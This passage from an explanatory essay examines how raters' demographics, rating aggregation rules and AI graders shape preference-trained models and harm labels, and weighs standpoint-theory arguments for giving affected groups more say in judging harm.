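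The researchers then used DPO to train seven openly available models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All seven were "uncensored" versions, meaning that the usual safety training had been removed or left out. DPO learns from pairs of answers, so the researchers paired answers that participants had rated better with answers they had rated worse. Each comparison between two groups of raters used the same number of ratings from both. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

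| Groups compared | How they rated the original answers | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women saw more toxicity | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's feedback |
| Liberals and conservatives | Liberals saw less emotional awareness | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' feedback |
| White and Black participants | White participants saw less emotional awareness | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with White participants' feedback |

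A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness means that about five more answers in every hundred passed. For scale, training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference in toxicity between training on women's feedback and training on men's. It raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and both differences in emotional awareness are more than half as large as that increase.

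All three differences were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.010. These values pool the results of the seven models, which all learned from the same participants. Agreement among the models therefore shows that the two sets of ratings differ, but not that ratings from new participants would differ in the same way. The risk that they would not is greatest for the comparison by race. The study had 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the White group's set was no larger. Each participant also rated a few randomly chosen answers, so the two groups did not rate all the same answers.

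A simple check would be to divide the White participants at random into two groups of 138, train a model on each group's feedback and compare the results. If the results often differed by 0.046, the gap between Black and White feedback would be weak evidence of a real difference between those groups.

### Effects on the other measure

Ali and colleagues also tested whether the choice of raters affected behavior the raters had not scored. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness. Toxicity did not differ significantly between models trained on emotional awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives, or from White and Black participants. The researchers conclude that a group's preferences affect the trained model without changing unrelated behavior.

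Another experiment complicates this conclusion. Training models only on toxicity ratings from all raters increased emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness ratings did. Training only on emotional awareness ratings also lowered toxicity by about 0.146. Training on one measure therefore had a large effect on the other, and only the differences between groups failed to carry over. Differences this small would be hard to detect on a measure that the training affected indirectly.

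### Strict raters and generous raters

In every comparison in the table, the group that found more fault with the original answers produced the model with the better score. Raters who are satisfied with the existing answers may give the model less to correct, so the results don't necessarily mean that White participants or liberals are better judges of emotional awareness.

Generous raters weaken the training only when their scores hide differences between answers. Scoring every answer a point higher than strict raters do would not matter, because DPO uses only which answer scored higher. But suppose strict raters score two answers 2 and 4 for emotional awareness, and generous raters score both 4. The strict raters teach the model to favor the second answer, while the generous ones give it nothing to learn from. Two groups can therefore give the same number of ratings but produce different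 numbers of useful pairs.

Inconsistent ratings would also weaken the training, but they probably don't explain the result for race. On toxicity, Black participants agreed with one another more than White participants did (0.44 against 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement). Conservatives agreed less than liberals did (0.33 against 0.39), so inconsistency could explain part of the difference between their results.

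Groups of raters may also differ in tastes unrelated to harm. *BA-DPO* (2026) studied annotators' biases toward certain answer lengths and formats, and found that DPO passed these biases on to the trained model in every setting tested. If one group liked long answers more than another did, the model trained on its ratings would probably write longer answers. A grader might then find those answers more emotionally aware because they had more room for sympathetic phrases.

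### Whose standard the grader applied

The results also depend on how GPT-4o mini scores toxicity and emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against those of two human experts, who scored 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time. With only 50 answers, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 95%. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out in a comparison between two models, but mistakes that favor one group's standard would bias the comparison.

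There is some evidence of such a leaning. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o mini's ratings of offensive or hateful text with human ratings in five datasets. The table shows the correlation between the model's ratings and each group's average rating, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Dataset | Black annotators | White annotators |
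|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The model matched White annotators more closely in all five datasets, and no other difference between groups was consistent across them. It matched women better than men in four of the five, but this difference was not reliable.

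Part of the gap between Black and White annotators may come from sample size. White annotators made up 62% to 83% of each dataset, so their averages usually drew on more people and were less noisy, which by itself raises a correlation. Race and gender together explained very little about whether GPT-4o mini gave the same label as a given annotator. A statistical model using only these two traits scored 0.015 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.213 when Alipour and colleagues added how difficult the text was, how readily the annotator took offense and how closely the annotator agreed with others in the same group.

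If GPT-4o mini's judgments of emotional awareness are also closer to those of White raters, it would tend to favor the model trained on White raters' feedback, even if Black users found the other model just as considerate. Nobody knows whether they are, because Alipour and colleagues studied only offensive and hateful language.

To find out, researchers could ask Black and White participants to score both trained models' answers without telling them which model wrote each one. If both groups preferred the model trained on White participants' feedback, that feedback probably gave the model more to correct. If each group preferred the model trained on its own feedback, the two groups want different things, and GPT-4o mini's judgment shows only which group's preferences it matches more closely.

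Even a grader that everyone trusted would measure the wording of answers, not their effect on readers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), which Ali co-wrote, reviews 210 safety benchmarks and points out that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only measure was the share of answers that passed or failed, which gives a mild insult the same weight as a threat.

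### The effect of the aggregation rule

Ali and colleagues found that how ratings were combined changed the trained models more than whether the feedback came from women or men. They trained models on toxicity ratings combined under five rules, and the amount of data also varied. Averaged over the five measures, raters disagreed on 85.3% of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, so a rule requiring full consensus would have left only about 260.

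| Rule | Scores before pairing (approximate) | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, but it also gave the models three times as many scores. The comparison therefore can't establish that disagreement carries a meaningful signal that developers should preserve, though Ali and colleagues take it as evidence of this. The poor result for unanimous ratings is even harder to interpret, because those models had about a twentieth of the data.

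Averaging lowered toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one score per answer, as majority voting does. The smaller amount of data therefore can't be the main reason majority voting did badly.

Ties are a more likely reason. Each answer had about three raters, who chose among five scores. If the three scores were 1, 2 and 5, none had a majority, and the researchers picked one at random. The average, 2.7, rounds to 3 and reflects all three opinions. When an answer had only two raters, any disagreement was a tie. Majority voting would therefore often amount to choosing one rater at random, and the two rules did produce similar results in the experiment.

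Averaging also hides disagreement, since ratings of 3, 3 and 3 produce the same score as ratings of 1, 3 and 5. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using everyone's ratings, but not for the claim that it helps to train a model on data that shows how much people disagree. To test that claim, researchers would have to use the same number of training pairs for every rule.

The same problem affects a comparison of rating scales. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, on three-point ratings by 0.225 and on yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. To make the yes-or-no version, the researchers dropped the neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

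### When the candidate answers are too alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. If both answers to the wheelchair user's question call her an inspiration, comparing them can't teach the model to drop the remark, even if every rater is disabled. The raters will choose for some other reason, such as length or tone, and the model will learn from that instead.

If a model includes the remark with probability q and the developer samples two answers independently, the chance that exactly one contains it is 2q(1 − q). Raters can therefore choose between an answer with the remark and one without it in half the pairs when q is 50%, but in only about 4% when q is 98%. At 98%, their opinion of the remark could affect about 40 of 1,000 comparisons.

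Models seem to offer less variety than people want. According to Ali and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 leading models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' answers reflected a much narrower range of preferences than the people's. Zhang and colleagues propose sampling answers so that they vary more. A developer who recruits more diverse raters but leaves the candidate answers unchanged may therefore see little benefit, and could wrongly conclude that the raters' backgrounds don't matter.

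Ali and colleagues largely avoided this problem. They used a model with no safety filtering and had it answer in five ways: with no special instruction, as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, and with a focus on equality. This gave their participants far more to disagree about than raters have when they compare two polite answers from the same commercial chatbot. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether rater composition can matter, but it may overstate how much it matters in ordinary training.

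### Which people AI graders agree with

AI graders now do much of the scoring in training, so their leanings can affect a model just as human raters' can. Reward models have leanings too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models' scores with people's opinions on controversial topics. The scores matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes favored harmful stereotypes. Instructing the models to favor a particular group's views did not solve the problem.

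The most detailed evidence on graders from 2026 comes from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). The study had 23 openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rate how offensive, polite or intimate 7,210 texts were, and compared their ratings with 43,402 from 971 people. It looked at how each group's ratings were spread over a five-point scale, because averages can mislead. In one example, four men and four women gave a comment the same average score for offensiveness. The men all chose one of two neighboring points, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and another found it very offensive.

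Their measure of similarity runs from 0 to 1, and shifting every rating by one point on the scale lowers it by 0.25. Most models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and people with a college degree better than people with less education. They matched men and women about equally well. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind normally used as graders, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one point. The order of the groups stayed the same for these models when the researchers adjusted for the number of annotators in each group, so an artifact is less likely here than in the earlier study of GPT-4o mini.

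Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling the grader whose views to represent often made this worse for instruction-following models. When they told these models to answer as a Black annotator, the match with Black annotators fell by 0.033 on average, and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For women, the match on offensiveness fell by 0.035.

The models seem to have exaggerated or invented differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling the models to answer as a Black annotator raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators gave lower politeness ratings than average, but telling the models to answer as an Asian annotator raised their ratings. Models without instruction training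 did better, since naming a group moved their ratings closer to that group's in every case. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction training causes the problem.

Rastogi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with the images in DIVE. They had a version of Google's Gemma model rate the images for harm and compared its ratings with those of each demographic group. The correlation was 0.024 when the prompt didn't describe the group, and 0.23 when it named the group's gender, generation and ethnicity. Both correlations are low, and they measure only whether the model and the people rank images in the same order. They wouldn't change if an instruction made the model rate every image as more harmful by the same amount, and that kind of shift accounts for much of the damage in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues.

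AI graders from different companies can share the same leanings. *StereoTales* (2026) compared how harmful models and 247 people in the United Kingdom rated 1,580 stereotypes to be. Overall, the models' ratings were only about 0.11 points lower than people's on a five-point scale. But the gap varied with the personal attribute the stereotype concerned, and it varied in a similar way for models from American, European and Chinese companies. Even if a developer uses graders from several companies, the graders may therefore all miss the same kinds of harm.

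On other questions, graders disagree about what is safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that in one case a Gemma grader gave the same safety label as another grader 84.6% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.02. This can happen when both graders call nearly everything safe but flag different answers. On violence and extremism, kappa for the Gemma grader was 0.64, so the graders' standards were much closer there.

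In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small models label posts and comments from four content-moderation datasets, and looked for labels that no human rater had chosen. All the models were less certain about texts that human raters disagreed on, as a developer would want. But when a model's label matched none of the human ones, the larger of the four models were more confident than the smaller ones, so reviewing only low-confidence posts could miss these labels.

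### Why graders can look better than they are

Developers usually test an AI grader against a single label that combines several people's ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that this often makes graders appear to match or surpass humans when the raters disagree. Suppose three people rate each answer and always split 2–1. On average, each of them agrees with the majority label 67% of the time. A grader that always gives the majority label scores 100% and looks better than the average rater, although it never agrees with the outvoted one. If the outvoted rater is usually a disabled person, the grader scores higher by ignoring her ratings.

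The grader's design also affects the results. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 240 combinations of prompt, scale and model for rating sentiment and toxicity, and 67% gave results that differed significantly from human ratings. Averaging three graders built on different models reduced the deviation on toxicity by 35%. Effects as small as the 0.035 difference between women's and men's feedback would be more convincing if they also appeared with several graders using different prompts.

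AI may be more useful for estimating how many members of a group would object to something than for answering as one of them. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models what percentage of women, men or nonbinary people would find a comment toxic. At least 50 members of the relevant group had rated each of the 120 comments. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's ratings. People who made the same kind of estimate were less accurate than the models and tended to underestimate how many would object.

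Matching three to five people is a weak standard, though. If 40% of a group finds a comment toxic, and n members each answer yes or no, the typical error of their average is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), or about 24 percentage points for four people. With the same typical error, a model's estimate of how many in the group would object could easily be 16% or 64%. With 50 people, the error falls to about 7 points.

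Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse for small groups and for people who belong to several groups at once, because the models have seen less text by or about them. Developers also have the most trouble finding raters from these groups. An AI estimate of their ratings can help a developer decide which answers to show them, but the developer still needs real ratings from them on at least a sample of answers to check the estimate.

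## The case that affected people judge harm better

Finding raters from a small group takes money and effort. One reason to do it anyway is that they may judge harm to their own group better than other people do. An impacted rater is someone who belongs to the group that a harm falls on, or who has lived through that harm. The argument for giving impacted raters more influence usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

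- **More evidence.** They know facts that others lack. The wheelchair user may know how often strangers call disabled people inspiring, and on what occasions.
- **Better interpretation.** They draw more accurate conclusions from facts that everyone has. Two raters may both know that such praise is common, but only one may notice that it implies low expectations.
- **Better groups.** A panel that includes them finds more problems than a uniform panel does, even if they are no better at judging individually.

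A group may also be entitled to a say whether or not it judges better, but that is a separate argument.

### What standpoint theory claims

Philosophers discuss the claims about evidence and interpretation under the name "standpoint theory". The idea goes back to Hegel, who argued that the slave's life reveals more about the relation between master and slave than the master's does. Marx applied it to workers, and feminist thinkers developed it from the 1970s on.

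Harding (1993) argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that ordinary research methods miss biases that all the researchers share. Repeating an experiment exposes a bias only if some of the researchers lack it, because only then will their results differ. Harding's remedy, which she calls strong objectivity, is to start research from the lives of people at the margins of a society, because this raises questions that people at the center don't think to ask. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, and the better they do it, the less men notice that it is work. A researcher who starts from women's lives will ask why this work falls to them, while one who starts from men's lives may take the arrangement as natural.

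Feedback pools have the same weakness, since checking how often raters agree can't expose an assumption that all of them share.

Harding's claim is narrower than many critics suppose. She writes that marginalized lives supply "the scientific problems and the research agendas", but not the solutions. Outsiders can start from those lives too, as Hegel, who was never a slave, started from the slave's. For harm ratings, her claim more clearly supports asking disabled people to help write the prompts and guidelines than counting their ratings twice. Once a guideline covers compliments that imply low expectations, a nondisabled rater may be able to apply it well.

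In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) rejects the ideas, often attributed to standpoint theory, that all members of a group share a fixed nature and that they automatically know more than others. She distinguishes a social location, which people have because of their place in society, from a standpoint, which they achieve by thinking critically about how that place affects what they and others know.

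Her main example is Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a novel by Barbara Neely, who solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family talks in front of Blanche as if she weren't there, so she hears things that outsiders never would, and other domestic workers tell her more. Because her living depends on reading her employers' characters, she has also learned to work out their motives quickly. She has no stake in the family's view of itself, so she questions what its members take for granted.

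Wylie also notes that workers in a Mexican border factory understand in detail how managers get more work out of them, but may lack the information to explain why the company moved the factory there. Wylie's later paper, *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, describes the advantage as contingent and specific to a problem or domain. A disabled rater may therefore be unusually good at recognizing condescension toward disabled people but no better than anyone else at judging instructions for making explosives.

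### Seeking evidence and deferring to it

If affected people do know more, others might still be able to learn what they know. In a 2023 article cited in *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, Lidal Dror argues that oppressed people tend to have an advantage because they have more relevant experiences and more reason to think about them. Dror thinks privileged people could in principle acquire the same knowledge, and are often to blame if they don't. He makes an exception for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like.

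That exception could apply to many harm ratings. To label whether a remark hurts disabled people, a rater partly has to judge how they feel. But a nondisabled researcher with good data may know more than a disabled rater without any about whether the remark makes employers less likely to hire disabled people.

Developers rarely know what a rater has experienced or thought about, and at best know which boxes the rater ticked on a form. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* treats group membership as an imperfect stand-in for the unobservable things that produce an advantage. This is a reason to seek evidence from members of the group, which demands less than accepting their conclusions. The essay leaves open whether there are moral reasons to go further.

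The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has criticized the stronger demand, which he calls deference. The members of a marginalized group who take part in decisions are often its better-off members, so deferring to them may do little for the rest. He also argues in an interview that hardship does not reliably teach people anything (Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022)).

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, accept standpoint theory but draw a similar warning from it. If a developer recruits more annotators from a marginalized group who have had no opportunity to develop the relevant understanding, the labels may not improve much, and the developer may become falsely confident that the problem is solved. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the "inspiration" remark, calling someone a "Strong Black Woman" sounds like praise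 but can be a harmful stereotype. They expect a Black woman who has thought about such patterns with others to recognize the stereotype more readily, but they don't expect every Black woman to do so.

One proposal is for developers to work with community leaders, civil society organizations and advocacy groups. This would probably bring in people who have thought harder about the harm. It would also increase the risk that Táíwò describes, since the leaders of such organizations are seldom typical of the people they speak for.

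### The diversity theorem

A well-known mathematical argument for the claim about groups comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, people look for the best of many possible solutions. Each person has a method that either improves on the current solution or gets stuck. When one member gets stuck, another takes over, and the group stops only when nobody can improve the solution.

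Suppose a draft answer has five faults. People who use method A notice faults 1, 2 and 3, people who use B notice 3 and 4, and people who use C notice only 5. A is the best method for someone working alone. But three people who all use A will leave two faults in place, while a group with one user of each method will fix all five. If 60% of the population uses A, 30% uses B and 10% uses C, even three people picked at random will fix 3.8 faults on average.

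Hong and Page's theorem generalizes this example. They assume that one problem solver is better than all the others, and that for every imperfect solution, somebody in the population can improve it. If the population is large enough, the top performers will all be copies of the best solver, and a group of copies gets stuck wherever one of them does. A large enough random group will include every method, so it will always reach the best solution.

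The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this makes the theorem trivial. It compares a group of clones with a group that can, by assumption, solve everything. She also argued that the quantities in the model don't correspond to human attributes. Hong and Page's "diversity" means variety in search methods, and mathematics can't show whether people of different ethnicities or genders use different methods.

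A more serious limitation for harm ratings is that the model assumes everyone recognizes an improvement as soon as somebody finds one. The people who use A and B would accept C's correction immediately, even though they had not noticed fault 5. Raters who disagree about harm don't share a view of what counts as an improvement, and if they vote, the people who use A and B will outvote whoever uses C. The theorem gives some reason to think that a varied panel can find more possible harms, but none to think that its majority label will be more accurate.

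Fazelpour and Fleisher rely instead on research in psychology and organizational science, which supports a more modest claim. Varied groups tend to do better on tasks that are complex, uncertain, or require knowledge of a particular setting, but variety makes little difference on routine tasks. Much of the benefit depends on members exchanging reasons, which raters who work alone cannot do. In one of their examples, an evaluator knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with an AI's output, so she notices that the output threatens someone's privacy. Without her explanation, the developer may take her rating for a mistake.

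Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that disagreement is useful even if nobody knows which side is right. If well-informed people disagree about many of the labels in a dataset, a developer should have less confidence in a model trained on it. This argument doesn't require affected people to be better judges than anyone else.

### Three pools and 25,500 comments

Goyal and colleagues had three pools of raters judge the same 25,500 comments from a defunct news-commenting platform. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. One pool of raters identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and the control pool as neither. Each comment received ratings from five people in each pool, on a scale from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic).

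The rater pools hardly differed overall. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ statistically significantly from the African American pool's. The gaps were wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and 29% lower than the African American pool's. For insults, the control pool's odds were 7% higher than the African American pool's.

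Despite these small differences, the pools differed greatly on some individual comments. The African American and control pools' average ratings differed by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ and control pools' averages did so on 12.5%. The disagreements went in both directions, so they largely canceled out.

One reader commented that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was Black and the victims white, and that this was surely an oversight. All five African American raters called the comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another reader wrote of feeling "the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four of the five control raters called that comment toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, so they illustrate the disagreements but don't show what is typical.

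Some of the 12% is probably due to chance, because an average of five ratings is noisy. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, two panels of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. If the standard deviation is half a point, this will happen less than 1% of the time. Goyal and colleagues published every individual rating, so other researchers can estimate the actual standard deviation.

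Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of the comments with large disagreements between panels mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the panels' average ratings were equal. They take this as support for using raters from the groups concerned. This support is weak, because comments about race and sexuality may divide any two panels more than comments about other topics do.

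They also trained a small language model on each pool's ratings and tested each model on three existing datasets. Each score below is the chance that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test set | Control ratings | LGBTQ ratings | African American ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
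| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on LGBTQ ratings did best on two tests and worst on the third. The one trained on African American ratings did best on the third and worst on the other two, though only barely on the first. These results don't favor impacted raters in general, but they aren't strong evidence against them, because HateCheck and Civil Comments did not take their labels from raters chosen for their identity.

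### Missed harm and amplified harm

In-group raters belong to the group that a piece of content is about, and out-group raters don't. *ModelCitizens* uses "missed harm" for harm that only in-group raters see, and "amplified harm" for cases where only out-group raters call something harmful.

The dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups. Of these, 2,520 are machine-written posts from an earlier collection, and the rest are the same posts with invented comments before and after them. Three in-group and three out-group raters, all living in the United States, scored each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic).

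The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Amplified harm was more common than missed harm for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were closer to balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

The 27.5% includes chance disagreement, as did the total in the study by Goyal and colleagues. A rough calculation from the dataset's published agreement scores suggests that two three-person panels from the same group would disagree on about a fifth of the posts, so most of the 27.5% may be ordinary variation between people. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a difference between the groups, because chance alone would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often.

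Out-group raters may have reported more harm than in-group raters partly because both were asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. In-group raters could consult their own reactions, while out-group raters had to guess how other people would react. Raters in DIVE also expected others to find images more harmful than they themselves did. A model trained on such guesses may block harmless posts, including posts that members of the group write about themselves.

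The researchers then trained copies of a Llama model on different labels and tested them on 669 posts:

| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

They conclude that in-group labels may provide a more reliable signal, and that pooling them with other labels dilutes it. But the difference between in-group and pooled labels is 0.3 percentage points, or two posts out of 669. The difference between in-group and out-group labels is larger, at about 19 posts.

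Even that difference doesn't show that in-group raters recognize harm better, because the test counted in-group labels as the correct answers. A model should do well when tested against labels from the same group that trained it, so the model trained on out-group labels might have scored higher if the test had used those labels instead. Training on out-group labels also produced about three-quarters of the improvement over the original model, so the two groups' judgments must have a lot in common.

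The model trained on in-group labels also improved on three outside datasets, by about two to four points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. One dataset measures how well a model follows Facebook's moderation rules, so it doesn't depend on the same in-group raters. But the published comparison leaves out the models trained on out-group and pooled labels, which might have improved just as much.

### When members of a group disagree

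If belonging to a group gives people reliable knowledge of what harms it, its members should agree with one another fairly often. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* tested this on reclaimed slurs, which began as insults but which some of their targets now use among themselves with pride or affection. Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators each chose a slur that their community had reclaimed and judged 100 online posts containing it. Their judgments included whether each use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech.

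The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As with DIVE, a score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The alpha scores were 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, two people would disagree half the time by chance. They would disagree 47% of the time at an alpha of 0.06 and about 40% of the time at 0.21.

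Only 21 people finished the task, six to nine for each word. They disagreed even though they came from networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, and so were probably more alike in education and profession than their communities as a whole.

Some of the disagreement arose because annotators saw only the text of each post, without its context. One annotator took a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album was called *Lemonade*, and another took it as nonsense. Alpha, like Cohen's kappa, can also be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. For the slur against Black people, alpha was −0.06 on whether to report a post if its author was not Black. Annotators may have disagreed, or almost all of them may have said yes.

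Annotators who often disagree about individual posts can still share more general knowledge. For two of the three words, annotators tended to report posts less often when they imagined that the author belonged to the group. Perspective API, Google's automated toxicity scorer, doesn't make that distinction and in effect treats every author as an outsider. For the slur against Black people, the average gap between its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not. The annotators could have told its designers that the author's identity matters, even though they couldn't agree on most of the posts. However, the study had no out-group annotators, so it can't show whether people outside the group would have known this too.

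### Victims of crime as jurors

A rater who has lived through a harm may know more about it, but may also be less impartial. Courts face this problem when they choose jurors. American lawyers routinely ask potential jurors whether they have been victims of a crime like the one on trial. The judge can still keep someone who says yes if that person seems able to decide on the evidence.

Experience of sexual abuse seems to influence how jurors judge child sexual abuse cases. *Child Victim Empathy Mediates the Influence of Jurors' Sexual Abuse Experiences on Child Sexual Abuse Case Judgments* (Jones, Bottoms and Sachdev, 2020) combined mock-jury research and found that people with such experience tended to judge cases more favorably to the child, partly because they felt more empathy for the child. Mock trials have no true verdict, so these results can't show whether empathy made anyone more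 accurate.

In December 2021, a federal jury in New York convicted Ghislaine Maxwell of helping the financier Jeffrey Epstein abuse teenage girls. One juror later told reporters that he had been sexually abused as a child and had told the other jurors about it while they discussed whether to believe the accusers. On a pretrial questionnaire, he had answered no when asked whether he, a relative or a friend had ever been a victim of sexual abuse.

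Maxwell asked for a new trial. Judge Alison Nathan questioned the juror under oath and denied the request on April 1, 2022. She found that he had filled in the form carelessly but not dishonestly, that he was not biased, and that she would not have removed him for cause if he had answered correctly. She did not decide whether his story had helped the other jurors or misled them, since federal rules generally prevent courts from examining what jurors said during deliberations.

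He may have told them something true and useful, for example that people can remember the core of a traumatic event and still get details wrong. He may also have been more inclined than others to believe the accusers because their experience resembled his own. With only one verdict, nobody can tell these possibilities apart.

Researchers could separate them in ratings if they had some items with known answers. Suppose they collect 100 remarks and establish from the speakers' other messages that 20 were meant as insults. Greater knowledge and a lower threshold for objecting would then produce different results:

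| Raters | Insults flagged (of 20) | Harmless remarks flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Out-group | 10 | 8 |
| In-group, with more knowledge | 16 | 8 |
| In-group, with only a lower threshold | 16 | 26 |

The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that the raters' impressions follow a bell curve. Both kinds of in-group rater find six more insults than the out-group raters do. The knowledgeable ones flag no additional harmless remarks, while those who are just quicker to object flag 18 more. A developer who looked only at the insults would mistake the raters who are quicker to object for knowledgeable ones.

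The *ModelCitizens* results count against the idea that impacted raters are just quicker to take offense, because for half of the groups, they more often cleared posts that outsiders had flagged. But partiality can also make people lenient. One comment in Goyal and colleagues' data said that white South Africans would rather die than share power. Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but none of the African American raters did. The African American raters may have known more about the history behind the comment, or minded a sweeping statement less because it was about somebody else. Although the comment mentions race, it disparages white South Africans, so by the usual argument they would be the impacted raters.

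Emotion is not proof of bias. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, Walter and Mossner (2026) ask whether oppressed people might have an emotional advantage as well as an intellectual one. Anger at a remark may distort a rater's judgment, or it may make the rater notice that something is wrong. Comparing how often angry and calm raters are right could help show which.

### Professionals and people with lived experience

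Developers often turn to professionals for difficult subjects, as OpenAI did when it had clinicians rate answers about psychosis and suicide. A psychiatrist who has treated hundreds of people with psychosis knows which signs tend to come before a crisis and how much patients differ. Someone who has had psychosis knows how an answer might have sounded during an episode, but may know only one case well.

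Wylie, writing about objectivity, notes that researchers want claims that fit one situation in detail and claims that hold in many situations, but usually have to give up some of one to get more of the other. This is why neither professional knowledge nor lived experience can replace the other. Professionals are likely to be better at predicting whether an answer will put people in danger, and medical outcomes provide some evidence on that question. People with lived experience may be better at recognizing when a correct and cautious answer sounds dismissive, which could make someone stop asking for help. A developer who asks both groups only whether an answer is "safe" will get a mixture of these two judgments.

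Professionals can also share a blind spot. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer people attending an AI conference examined four types of AI system in a 90-minute workshop. One group of four considered a mental health chatbot for queer youth, trained on therapy transcripts. They worried that the transcripts would come from a profession that lacks diversity and has a history of treating queer identities as illnesses. They also acknowledged that such a chatbot might do more good than harm for someone who can't safely see a supportive therapist. The workshop had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether an ordinary audit would have missed these concerns. Most participants also had technical backgrounds, which makes it harder to know how much their concerns came from being queer.

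Activists combine personal experience with long study of a harm, so they may best fit Wylie's idea of people with a standpoint. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Zeerak Waseem in which amateur annotators were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to label content racist or sexist. This pattern resembles the amplified harm in *ModelCitizens*. Waseem treated the amateurs' extra labels as mistakes, which assumes that the activists were right.

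Experts on one kind of harm can still cause another, since someone who is very good at recognizing sexism may still misread a dialect. Goyal and colleagues also cite research by Davidson and colleagues in which a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with white users.

### The burden of exposure

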